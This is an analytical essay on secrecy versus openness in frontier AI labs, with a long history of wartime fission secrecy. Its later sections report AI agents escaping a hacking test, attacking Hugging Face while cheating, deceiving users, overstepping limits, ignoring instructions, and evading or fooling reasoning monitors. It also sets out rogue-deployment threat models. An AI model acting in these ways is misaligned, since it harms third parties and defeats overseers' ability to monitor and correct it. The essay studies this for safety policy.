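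It makes sense to apply the calculation to each measure separately. Basic precautions, such as background checks for the people who know the most, probably slow research very little and need only a small benefit to justify them. Strict compartments could slow it a great deal, because researchers learn less from other teams and may repeat work that colleagues have already done. Aschenbrenner wanted rigid compartments, but Thiergart, who is trying to make SL5 possible, thinks that the extreme ones typical of secret government programmes would reduce labs' productivity prohibitively.

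### Safety research and hiring

A slowdown would affect safety research too, perhaps more than other work. Many safety researchers experiment on the newest models, for example by retraining them or looking for ways past a monitoring system. Under strict security, few people could have access to those models, and each experiment might need approval. Studying a model's internal workings produces large amounts of data that might reveal something about its weights, so the lab might not let researchers take that data out of the secure area.

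This weakens Aschenbrenner's argument that a larger lead leaves more time for safety. If security slowed safety research by 30%, a twelve-month pause would produce only about eight months' worth of research. The pause might still be worthwhile if the lab would otherwise have had no time for one.

Hiring would also become harder. Thiergart says that a very high proportion of the labs' technical staff are not American citizens, and that some may be impossible to replace. American security clearances take too long for an industry that moves so fast, and few leading engineers want to move to a data centre in the desert. She adds that China has a much larger pool of talent, so the United States needs the foreigners who want to work for it. She would rather develop new ways of vetting them than exclude them. This is probably less secure, but it might keep the people who produce the most valuable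 research.

### Beijing begins to close

A leader that keeps its work secret may also lose access to its rivals' work, if they respond by closing too. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, July 2026) reported that Chinese authorities had discussed new export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and had also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. Concern about American models such as Mythos was one of the reasons.

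On 16 October the Chinese government published a draft. It would add 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that passes any one of three thresholds:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it. No Chinese model had reached this by 20 October, and the largest were at about a fifth of it.
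- It has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models do, including Kimi K3.
- It is among the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance, safety or use.

The scope of the Chinese export controls is still uncertain. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, the size and ranking thresholds apply to models trained on "important data", a legal category covering information whose leak could harm national security or the economy. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) calls the range of controlled technologies unsettled. Public consultation ended on 15 November, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal on 3 December. A temporary duty to register exports of the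 listed technologies has applied since 16 October.

The draft is much less restrictive than a lock-down in Aschenbrenner's sense. It exempts methods already made public in papers or open releases. China's commerce ministry also promises automatic licences for open-source development, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Foreigners could still use Chinese models over the internet (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases by 22 October, according to a social media account linked to state television and cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The exemption for public technology also gives companies a reason to release their largest models before the rules are final.

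Some Chinese companies are becoming more cautious anyway. In November, Ding and Anderson reported that Alibaba had released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without its weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models. But Alibaba's decision may have had little to do with the draft, since the company had already withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max in September 2025, according to Epoch AI's data.

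Secrecy in American labs probably did not cause the change either. Those labs had stopped publishing their main advances by 2024, yet Chinese companies kept releasing weights for another two years. The ministry says it wants to keep dangerous tools from terrorists and other malicious groups, and in ChinaTalk's view it also wants to protect intellectual property. A country that is catching up has more to protect than before. Beijing might well have tightened its rules even if American labs had published everything, although American restrictions on the most capable models may have encouraged it to do so.

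The loss to American labs would depend on how much they use Chinese work, which only they know. It would be small at first if DeepSeek and others kept publishing papers, and would grow if Chinese labs pulled ahead in some area and kept their methods secret.

Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, argues that export restrictions push foreign customers towards competitors, and that America should make its AI indispensable around the world, with exceptions for military uses and hostile governments. American labs could sell their models abroad and still keep their training methods secret. But more customers would give rivals more chances to collect outputs and train on them, and a hostile company can buy access through somebody else. Labs that followed his advice would have to watch for customers who collect outputs in bulk, and perhaps leave their most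 sensitive abilities out of the public versions.

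## Fission secrecy in 1939–1945 as a test case

Physicists faced a similar choice in 1939, when they learned that uranium might make a bomb possible and feared that Germany would build one first. Some tried to stop publication of research on the subject. Aschenbrenner cited their eventual success in support of lock-down, because he believed that withholding one measurement had led the German project to choose the wrong material. The surviving German reports make it possible to check this claim.

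### Szilard's campaign

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. British physicists correctly thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they found the idea of scientific secrecy alien, according to Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), a history based on letters and interviews.

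In January 1939 in New York, Szilard heard about nuclear fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough new neutrons, they would split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work secret. "Nuts!" Fermi replied. He thought a chain reaction was unlikely and that publishing was basic to scientific morality.

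Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, saying that he might later send a cable asking for secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about other matters and didn't mention secrecy. Joliot's team heard nothing more for weeks, and in March it published its finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing, and they sent their papers to Physical Review the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. After Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him, Fermi asked the journal to hold the papers back.

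Szilard's friends won promises of support from physicists in Britain and Washington. Niels Bohr doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion, and thought it would be difficult or impossible to keep important results from military experts, but he agreed. Joliot refused. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and as far as he knew, the plan came from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. His team also needed credit for its discoveries to raise money for research on nuclear power, and he expected private copies of the papers to reach Germany anyway.

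On 22 April 1939 Joliot's team published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research programmes followed in both countries. This is the best evidence in the episode that publishing helped a rival. But chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, so German scientists might have reached the same conclusion a little later without Joliot.

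When war broke out in September, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while those in the neutral United States carried on. In the spring of 1940 Fermi measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and got a very low figure. Szilard asked him not to publish it, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, eventually persuaded him to keep it secret. Louis Turner at Princeton also agreed to hold back a paper. He hadn't realised that it described the easiest route to a bomb, through the element now called plutonium. But in June two Berkeley physicists published the first step of that route because they hadn't seen the connection with fission.

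After protests from as far away as Britain, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee of physicists approved the harmless ones for publication and circulated the rest among a few researchers. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates. The government was not involved. A 2021 book review in Inference recounts that Physical Review also held back the letters announcing the discovery of plutonium until after the war.

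### Whether the graphite secret misled Germany

Fermi's figure mattered because a reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Heavy water works well but was very scarce. Graphite, a form of carbon, was easier to get, but a few parts per million of boron can spoil it.

In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested graphite in Heidelberg and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German project chose heavy water and never had enough. Werner Heisenberg, one of the project's leading physicists, later blamed the choice on Bothe's experiment. Weart thought Fermi's absorption figure for graphite might conceivably have changed the course of the war if he had published it.

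*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) recalculates the wartime results with modern data. The figures below, in millibarns, measure how readily a material absorbs neutrons, so lower is better.

| Material | Wartime figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Pure carbon, according to Fermi in 1940 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Pure carbon, according to Bothe in 1941 | 7.5 | 3.2 |
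| The German graphite that Bothe tested | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| The graphite that completed the first American reactor in 1942 | 5.0 | 4.1 |

Bothe's figure for neutron absorption was badly wrong for pure carbon but roughly right for German graphite. Another physicist on the project had calculated that a chain reaction was impossible if absorption exceeded 7.8 millibarns. The graphite was almost at that limit, so a reactor built from it would have been impractically large.

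The Germans also learned of the impurities in April 1941, when Wilhelm Hanle reported boron in the same graphite. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the boron but considered purer carbon practically impossible to make. Manufacturers had used American petroleum coke until imports stopped in January 1940, and the steel industry needed the coke that Germany had. The army also wanted weapons in time for the war, so it handed the project to a civilian ministry. Park and colleagues note that Mark Walker, a historian of the German project, had already challenged Heisenberg's version.

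The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too. In January 1941 Fermi burned a sample and found less than half the expected absorption in the ash. He missed the boron that had escaped during burning, as Bothe did two weeks later. A small Pennsylvania company had found an unusually pure coke that solved the problem, and physicists learned about it in the winter of 1941–42. The government then took over the production of the country's largest graphite manufacturer, from which the physicists wanted 250 tons. Even Fermi's secret figure was probably close to the truth by accident, since his team got 4.9 when they repeated the measurement in 1942.

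Fermi's figure matched one that Heisenberg had already predicted from theory. If Fermi had published it in 1940, the Germans would have had a reason to doubt Bothe's result at once and to look for purer graphite while the army was still willing to pay. A Siemens manager claimed in 1947 that his company could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940, but a reactor needed hundreds of tons. Secrecy therefore probably deprived Germany of a useful hint, but Germany is unlikely to have built a reactor even with it.

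### What compartments cost, and what they failed to stop

Secrecy within the German project may have harmed it as much as American secrecy did. The army distributed reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never received Hanle's. With Hanle's result and a better value for how carbon scatters neutrons, Bothe could have calculated a figure of 5.0 for pure carbon, almost the same as the American one.

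The United States also lost time because a document didn't reach the right people. In 1941 a British committee sent a report concluding that the United States might be able to build a bomb without great difficulty, but the chairman of the American uranium committee didn't pass it on. A British visitor came to find out what had happened and convinced Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research. In Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a historian, calls this the real turning point.

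When the army took over the bomb programme, which became the Manhattan Project, General Leslie Groves wanted people to know only what their own jobs required. Richard Feynman, a young physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, recalled a computing group that solved three problems in nine months without knowing what they were for. After the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, got permission to tell the group, it solved nine in three months. Feynman may have exaggerated, and the group had also learned to run several problems at once, so ignorance may not explain the whole difference. He also recalled that staff at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, knew too little about the material to store it safely. Los Alamos had to insist on telling them how an accidental chain reaction could start.

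Los Alamos was more open internally. Oppenheimer held regular meetings where scientists from different groups discussed the whole project, although Groves disliked these meetings. They made it easier for scientists to help one another, but they also helped Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team who was spying for the Soviet Union. Stricter compartmentalization would have limited what he heard about other people's work, but it couldn't have kept the plutonium bomb from him, because he was helping to design it.

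The Soviet Union tested a close copy of that bomb in August 1949. Nobody knows how much time espionage saved, since a shortage of uranium also held the Soviet project back. Secrecy had even given the American project away. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

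By September 1945 Bush doubted the science was worth hiding. He told President Truman that the secret of the bomb lay mainly in its construction and in manufacturing processes. He added that the country could not keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists.

### Gross and the secret patents

The bomb project doesn't show how much secrecy slows research in general. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) studies a programme better suited to that question. From July 1940 the American patent office could order inventors to keep their inventions secret. It issued about 11,200 orders during the war, covering roughly one patent application in 25. The subjects included radar, codes and synthetic rubber. Gross left out the Manhattan Project's patents because most of them stayed secret after the war.

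Officials chose important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would be misleading. Gross compared secret patents with ordinary ones of the same type and year, then checked whether the difference depended on how long the secrecy had lasted. The length varied because the government lifted nearly all the remaining secrecy orders on 30 November 1945, when an invention from 1940 had usually been secret for years and one from 1945 only for months.

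Longer secrecy meant fewer later inventions built on a patent. Among applicants outside the government's wartime research programme, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940, which were kept secret for longer. The gap came mostly from inventions that followed within three or four years, and it faded after that. Gross describes this as a missing generation of follow-on invention.

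He found no such effect for the government's research contractors. They could ask for permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers, which may be why secrecy did less damage in their case. This is encouraging for anyone who wants AI labs to share methods within a trusted group.

The orders also changed what companies worked on. Companies that had all their wartime applications in a field sequestered were about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50 than expected from the trend for companies with hardly any secrecy orders. Some of the effect lasted until 1960, and small companies suffered most. But the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, so the total loss to American invention may have been small.

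Gross tested whether the orders worked by tracking words that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. Words from secret patents became more common in other patents and in books only once the orders ended in 1945. This is good evidence that the inventions stayed out of public view. It does not show what German or Soviet spies knew, and other wartime security rules may have contributed to the result.

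### Fission and frontier AI

Szilard's first attempt at secrecy failed although only two groups, in New York and Paris, were doing the crucial experiment. Breit succeeded partly because nearly all important American physics papers went through the office of one journal. AI has more groups and no such office, since any lab can post its work online. However, AI companies can order their employees to keep quiet and have commercial reasons to do so. The leading American labs therefore stopped describing their main methods even though nobody like Breit organised them. Breit passed withheld papers to researchers who needed them, but competing companies keep their methods from one another, so their secrecy probably hinders American research more than his did.

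After working on the bomb, Szilard and the physicist James Franck argued that its underlying ideas couldn't stay secret and that many countries could build one if they had the fissile material, according to CERN Courier. The United States spent $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, five times Bush's estimate, and well over half of that went on producing the material. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. Fermi's carbon figure was a little like an algorithmic secret, because it showed that graphite could replace a scarcer material. Germany couldn't have done much with the figure because it lacked pure graphite, but a Chinese lab can try a better training method on the chips it already has. A leaked AI method could therefore be more useful than the graphite case suggests.

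Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the design of a bomb, but the Soviets still had to build reactors and make plutonium, and they tested their first bomb four years later. By contrast, someone who stole the weights of a frontier model could use it as soon as they had enough chips to run it. Ending publication did not stop Fuchs, so the failure to keep out Soviet spies is a stronger argument for guarding weights than for ending publication.

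Szilard was right that a rival programme existed. *Eine Waffenschmiede* (Walker 2014) describes how the German army took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics at the start of the war and made it the centre of its fission research. But the army gave the project up in February 1942, and the United States did not start producing a bomb until late that year. Because Germany had largely dropped out by then, for reasons other than secrecy, the outcome of the war can't show that secrecy wins a race like the one in AI. The Americans went on guarding their secrets from Germany, but the Soviet Union, their ally, stole them. Today's rivals are easier to identify, since Chinese labs release models that are only months behind American ones, although the Chinese government may not be trying to build AGI.

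The physicists who organised the censorship expected it to be temporary, and even military planners thought most of it would end soon after the war. The patent orders ended quickly because officials agreed on an end date and required agencies to list any exceptions. Fewer than 800 orders remained by the end of 1945, most of them on nuclear energy. Nobody set an end date for the secrecy around the bomb, and that secrecy became permanent.

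## Whether secrecy costs scrutiny of misaligned systems

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Kokotajlo, who once worked at OpenAI, argues against secret AGI projects because foreign spies would probably learn what such a project was doing, while most of the scientists who might notice a fault in the AI would not. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which was hidden from Congress but not from Stalin. His main worry is misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend.

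Aschenbrenner shared that worry but thought secrecy would make AGI safer, because a lab with a longer lead can pause without being overtaken. His argument also depends on the lab using the pause to find and fix what is wrong with its AI.

Kokotajlo's argument against secrecy goes like this:

1. In a secret project, a few dozen people in a hurry judge the AI they have built.
2. They will miss some of its faults, or talk themselves into ignoring them.
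3. Outsiders would notice some of those faults if they could examine the AI.
4. Secrecy stops them from examining it.

Both arguments could be right, except that Kokotajlo doubts that a lab's own staff can find much in the extra time. Suppose a safety team has a 20% chance each month of finding a particular fault. It has a 49% chance of finding the fault in a three-month pause and a 93% chance in a twelve-month pause, so a longer lead helps a lot. But if the team misses the fault because of an assumption all its members share, the chance may stay near zero however long they look.

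### Why Kokotajlo turned against secrecy

Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that labs typically had a new capability for three to nine months before they announced it. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to keep quiet for longer, because they would fear a public backlash, competitors speeding up and attempts to shut them down. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the newest systems were trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their findings and decide how to respond, which might include deciding whether to retrain a model so that people could follow its thinking, even though this would be expensive and make the model weaker.

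Kokotajlo worries more about an AI that hides its fault than one that visibly does the wrong thing, because a single hidden fault could be catastrophic once people have given the AI wide access and responsibility. He compares AGI to SpaceX's Starship rockets, which kept blowing up even though engineers could simulate them using well-understood physics. Nobody has comparable laws for predicting what aims an AI will acquire in training.

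He thinks a secret project would most likely end with a misaligned superhuman AI that its owners believe is safe. His evidence doesn't establish this. He gives percentages in a footnote, but they add up to 95 and include two categories missing from his list. But the case against secrecy doesn't depend on that forecast, as long as a small group in a hurry would miss things that others would have noticed.

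Kokotajlo used to oppose openness about AGI because he thought it would intensify the race. He changed his mind when he came to believe that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China would use spying to find out what was happening. This reasoning addresses worries about China better than worries about other American labs, which presumably spy on one another less and would learn more from a public announcement.

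He would keep model weights away from terrorists, but he wants labs to disclose what their best internal systems can do and publish their reasons for thinking those systems safe. He would also let at least ten thousand outside researchers study the systems under heavy monitoring. He estimates that 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower would then go into looking for misalignment and working on ways to prevent it. He concedes that bad actors would learn some things sooner, and that the same few people would still make the decisions.

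### Whether labs spend their time on safety

Bostrom and Aschenbrenner both valued a lead because it gives a developer the option to pause. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a lab in a close race finds it hard to stop. It is weaker evidence that a lab with a big lead would stop, because no lab has had such a lead since.

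Between July and September, both Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless stopped some of their work.

| Month | Company | What it stopped | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Anthropic | All tests of its models' hacking ability | Models had broken into real organisations during tests |
| August | OpenAI | Internal work on its Astra model that didn't meet stricter requirements | Astra's hacking ability |
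| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning, for several weeks | An effort to improve security and alignment |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Another escape by an AI agent |

Anthropic began reviewing the records of its past tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face. It halted the tests the same day, according to News Anyway's *AI Model Containment Failures Expose Cracks in Frontier Safety Testing* (2026). In more than 141,000 tests, Anthropic found three cases, dating back to April, of models entering real organisations' systems. Anthropic's 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, reports the pause in its riskier training. Axios reported OpenAI's two-week pause, and Gioino's Fortune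 article *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026) describes the September stop as OpenAI's second training pause in three months.

Most of these pauses followed accidents, but OpenAI restricted Astra after judging what the model might be able to do. None of the pauses happened because a company had a comfortable lead and wanted to use the time. The two companies were close competitors throughout, so a lab evidently doesn't need a large lead to stop for a few weeks. But a competitor can't gain much in a few weeks, so we can't infer much from these pauses about the six-month stop Aschenbrenner had in mind.

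Publicity may have made the pauses easier to justify, but OpenAI had also withdrawn a model before the public knew of any problem. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that an internal model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and posted them online. OpenAI withdrew the model, improved its safeguards and then resumed using it internally. The withdrawal slowed the company's research, and no law required it. Advocates of lock-down could cite this as a case of a secretive lab correcting itself. But the public didn't hear about the incident for at least ten weeks, during which OpenAI celebrated the same model's results in mathematics without mentioning any misbehaviour.

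The September pause was short, and by late November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews OpenAI's own safety findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In some tests, the new model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and it showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. OpenAI had spent at least some of its time on safety, but its newest model was in some ways harder to check than the one before.

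### What METR learned under secrecy

Outsiders can examine a system that stays secret. The most thorough attempt so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning. The companies also answered a questionnaire about what the models could do, how they used and monitored the models, and how fast progress was.

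METR investigated whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Its main finding was that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the agents couldn't have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected the danger to grow substantially within months.

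The evidence about motive came partly from 44 incidents in which agents deliberately went against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Companies had reported some of these incidents to METR privately. When a task was hard, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete it or appear to complete it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain lasting power.

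METR used its access to AI companies to establish things that nobody could have established from published papers. For its most reassuring finding, the companies gave it enough confidential information about the design of their best models to show that none could carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read this text were likely to catch a great deal of misbehavior. A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic, playing a misbehaving AI to test the company's monitoring. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the plan almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes.

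In November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that some of the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. If this is right, METR's reassuring finding about the March models may not hold for the November ones. METR wants to repeat its assessment periodically because new models can quickly make a one-off examination out of date.

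### What METR couldn't ask or say

The companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But each could redact or anonymise its own non-public information. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says companies removed some interesting details that supported its main claims.

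Any company could also withdraw without the public knowing, as long as it did so before approving the use of its information. A company that disliked what METR was finding could have left, and readers would not have known that the report covered only the companies with less to hide.

METR depends on good relations with the labs and acknowledges that this affected its work. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but the report doesn't identify which of the four companies was most careless.

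Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that each question METR asked the companies had to have an obvious connection to misalignment. METR could ask whether a company's models reasoned in something other than human language, and all four companies said theirs didn't. It couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail, although the answer might have revealed something nobody had thought to ask about. Staff at the companies passed the answers up to lawyers and communications people, and METR got back what Cotra calls "a Very Official Response".

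For several months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss all the material. Once the companies had finished their redactions and the group could talk to more of its peers, new considerations and ways of framing the problem came up. Kokotajlo had predicted that a small silo inside a lab would miss things. Cotra's account suggests that a small silo of outside examiners can miss things too, even when its members are experts with no stake in the product.

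### Three accounts of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on the test. The public learned about this in stages.

Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. According to Transformer, state laws on AI safety would apparently not have required OpenAI to report the incident. Victims can't be relied on to report such incidents either, since two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into didn't know until Anthropic told them.

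In its own 38-page report, published in August, OpenAI disclosed that an internal research model it had never released was responsible for much of the activity, and that it had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. It also concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe.

OpenAI had warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May it saw models getting out of their test environment and let the test continue, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) gives the later dates. A different team found related evidence on 27 June, and an outage on 5 July led to a security response. The agents attacked Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI took about another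 week to work out what had happened.

These missed warnings support Kokotajlo's claim that insiders overlook things. But OpenAI's staff had the expertise to understand the warnings and failed to connect them or act on them. The company could fix much of that without showing anything to outsiders, through better monitoring and a central incident team, both of which it has promised.

The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's 91-page *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Cotra, her METR colleague Hjalmar Wijk and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents worked together through a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Of the agents, 95% ran on the unreleased model. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that some described themselves as sacrificing their own success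 for the good of the "swarm".

Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report quotes essentially none of the models' reasoning. METR did quote it. A reader of OpenAI's report could see the attack as a security failure in which models tried too hard to pass a test. METR's excerpts also show agents deferring to a group that no human had set up. Cotra considered the incident "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with those of six months earlier. That is one investigator's opinion, but outsiders could hardly have debated it from OpenAI's report alone.

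Jackson and Ford report that the three investigators had six days to review more than a thousand long transcripts and over a million message board entries. OpenAI restricted them to events between 26 June and 13 July, so they couldn't examine how it had handled the first warnings in May. OpenAI also didn't let them use the unreleased model. They got a much more complete set of data only on their last visit, and Greenblatt said this data greatly changed their understanding of what the agents had been trying to do.

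They had so much to read that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. Wijk called its analysis "very credulous" because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators noticed no lies in Sol's work but weren't confident they would have spotted any. With more people or more time, they would have depended on it less.

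### Models that never leave the lab

A lab can avoid much outside scrutiny by keeping its best model for itself, even if it publishes all its research. Customers, journalists and academics find faults in public models by using them, which they can't do with a model kept inside the lab. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said at a briefing in September that models inside the labs hadn't necessarily gone through much safety testing and sometimes ran without safeguards. He also thought, as Gioino reported, that the tests labs publish before a release might not reflect how the labs had used the model.

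Mills's article of 24 November drew on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely. Some employees wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how representative they are.

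An internal model is harder for terrorists to misuse and for rivals to copy by training on its answers. But a misaligned model can do damage without reaching a customer, as the Hugging Face attack showed. It might also sabotage the research behind its successors. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports researchers' warning that internal testing and use carry their own risks.

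The law does little to replace the scrutiny that a public release brings. According to Transformer, California requires the largest developers to report regularly on the risks of internal use, but the reports go privately to a state office where a single adviser reviews them. An earlier version of the bill would have made the reports public, but companies objected. From January 2028, Illinois will require outside auditors to check whether companies follow their own safety plans, but not whether the plans are adequate.

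Companies sometimes volunteer information about internal progress. In November, Pachocki released pretraining figures in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that measure how well the company's models predict text (lower is better). GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and the latest models score below 0.8. He acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects new abilities to appear at scores of 0.68 to 0.70 and doesn't know what they will be.

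Such figures are of little use to a rival trying to train a better model, although Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing how close a race is can make the racers less careful. The figures help outsiders see that a powerful system is coming, but somebody has to examine the model to find out whether it is misaligned.

### A few examiners or thousands

Supporters of lock-down can reply that this kind of scrutiny doesn't require openness. Published papers would not have revealed what OpenAI's agents were doing, because the evidence was in internal records that no lab would post online. A few experts could read those records, run the models, question the staff and keep what they learned secret. METR's recommendations after the attack fit this reply fairly well. METR wants independent experts to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with permission to run the models involved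 and analyse the training data.

A small group is also less likely to leak. If examiners leak at the same rate as the lab employees in the earlier example, the chance that at least one of 20 leaks a secret in a year is about 2%. With ten thousand researchers, a leak is almost certain, though Kokotajlo's researchers would have neither weights nor training code to pass on. Even with small groups, some companies fear that examiners who work inside their offices will take proprietary information to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

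So far, though, the companies have decided what examiners may see and publish, and the terms vary widely. The pilot review in CNA's report lasted from 21 July to 11 August and gave METR and Redwood access to OpenAI's internal code. They agreed to publish only a broad summary of their 61-page report, and they couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. In October, METR reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

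| Examination in 2026 | What the examiners could see | What the company controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models, their reasoning, answers to a questionnaire | Redaction of its own information; could leave unseen |
| Hugging Face investigation | Records from 26 June to 13 July, but not the main model | The scope, the period and the time on site |
| Pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring | Code, documents and some staff | Redactions that the examiners couldn't disclose |
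| Review of Anthropic's risk report | The risk report itself | Could veto or redact, but did neither |

The agreements OpenAI signed with four outside groups in November may be better in this respect, since one of them, Apollo Research, says OpenAI can't demand redactions just because a finding is unfavourable (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

A few experts are probably enough when everybody knows what to look for. METR could settle whether models reasoned in text because it knew to ask. Unknown problems are harder to find, and here Cotra's experience favours wider scrutiny, because her group's thinking improved as soon as it could talk to more people. The investigators at OpenAI also changed their view of the incident when they saw more of the data. A lab that chooses its own examiners and approves their questions in advance is unlikely to learn about a problem that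 neither it nor they had imagined.

But thousands of outsiders would help only if they could see the relevant evidence. Kokotajlo's ten thousand researchers might find that a model lies in some unexpected situation. They would not have discovered 1,200 agents cooperating in a private test, because access to a model doesn't include the records of what its owner does with it. A small team with the complete records would have had a better chance if OpenAI had invited the team in May rather than after the attack.

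A lab could therefore keep its training methods from competitors and still disclose serious incidents, its models' abilities and its reasons for thinking the models safe. Investigators would need more than that to find out why a model misbehaves. METR wants them to trace misbehaviour back to the training that produced it, which would require a lab to show them some of its most closely guarded methods.

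## Arrangements between full publication and full secrecy

The arrangements between full publication and full secrecy differ mainly in who sees the sensitive material.

| Arrangement | Who sees more than under lock-down | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
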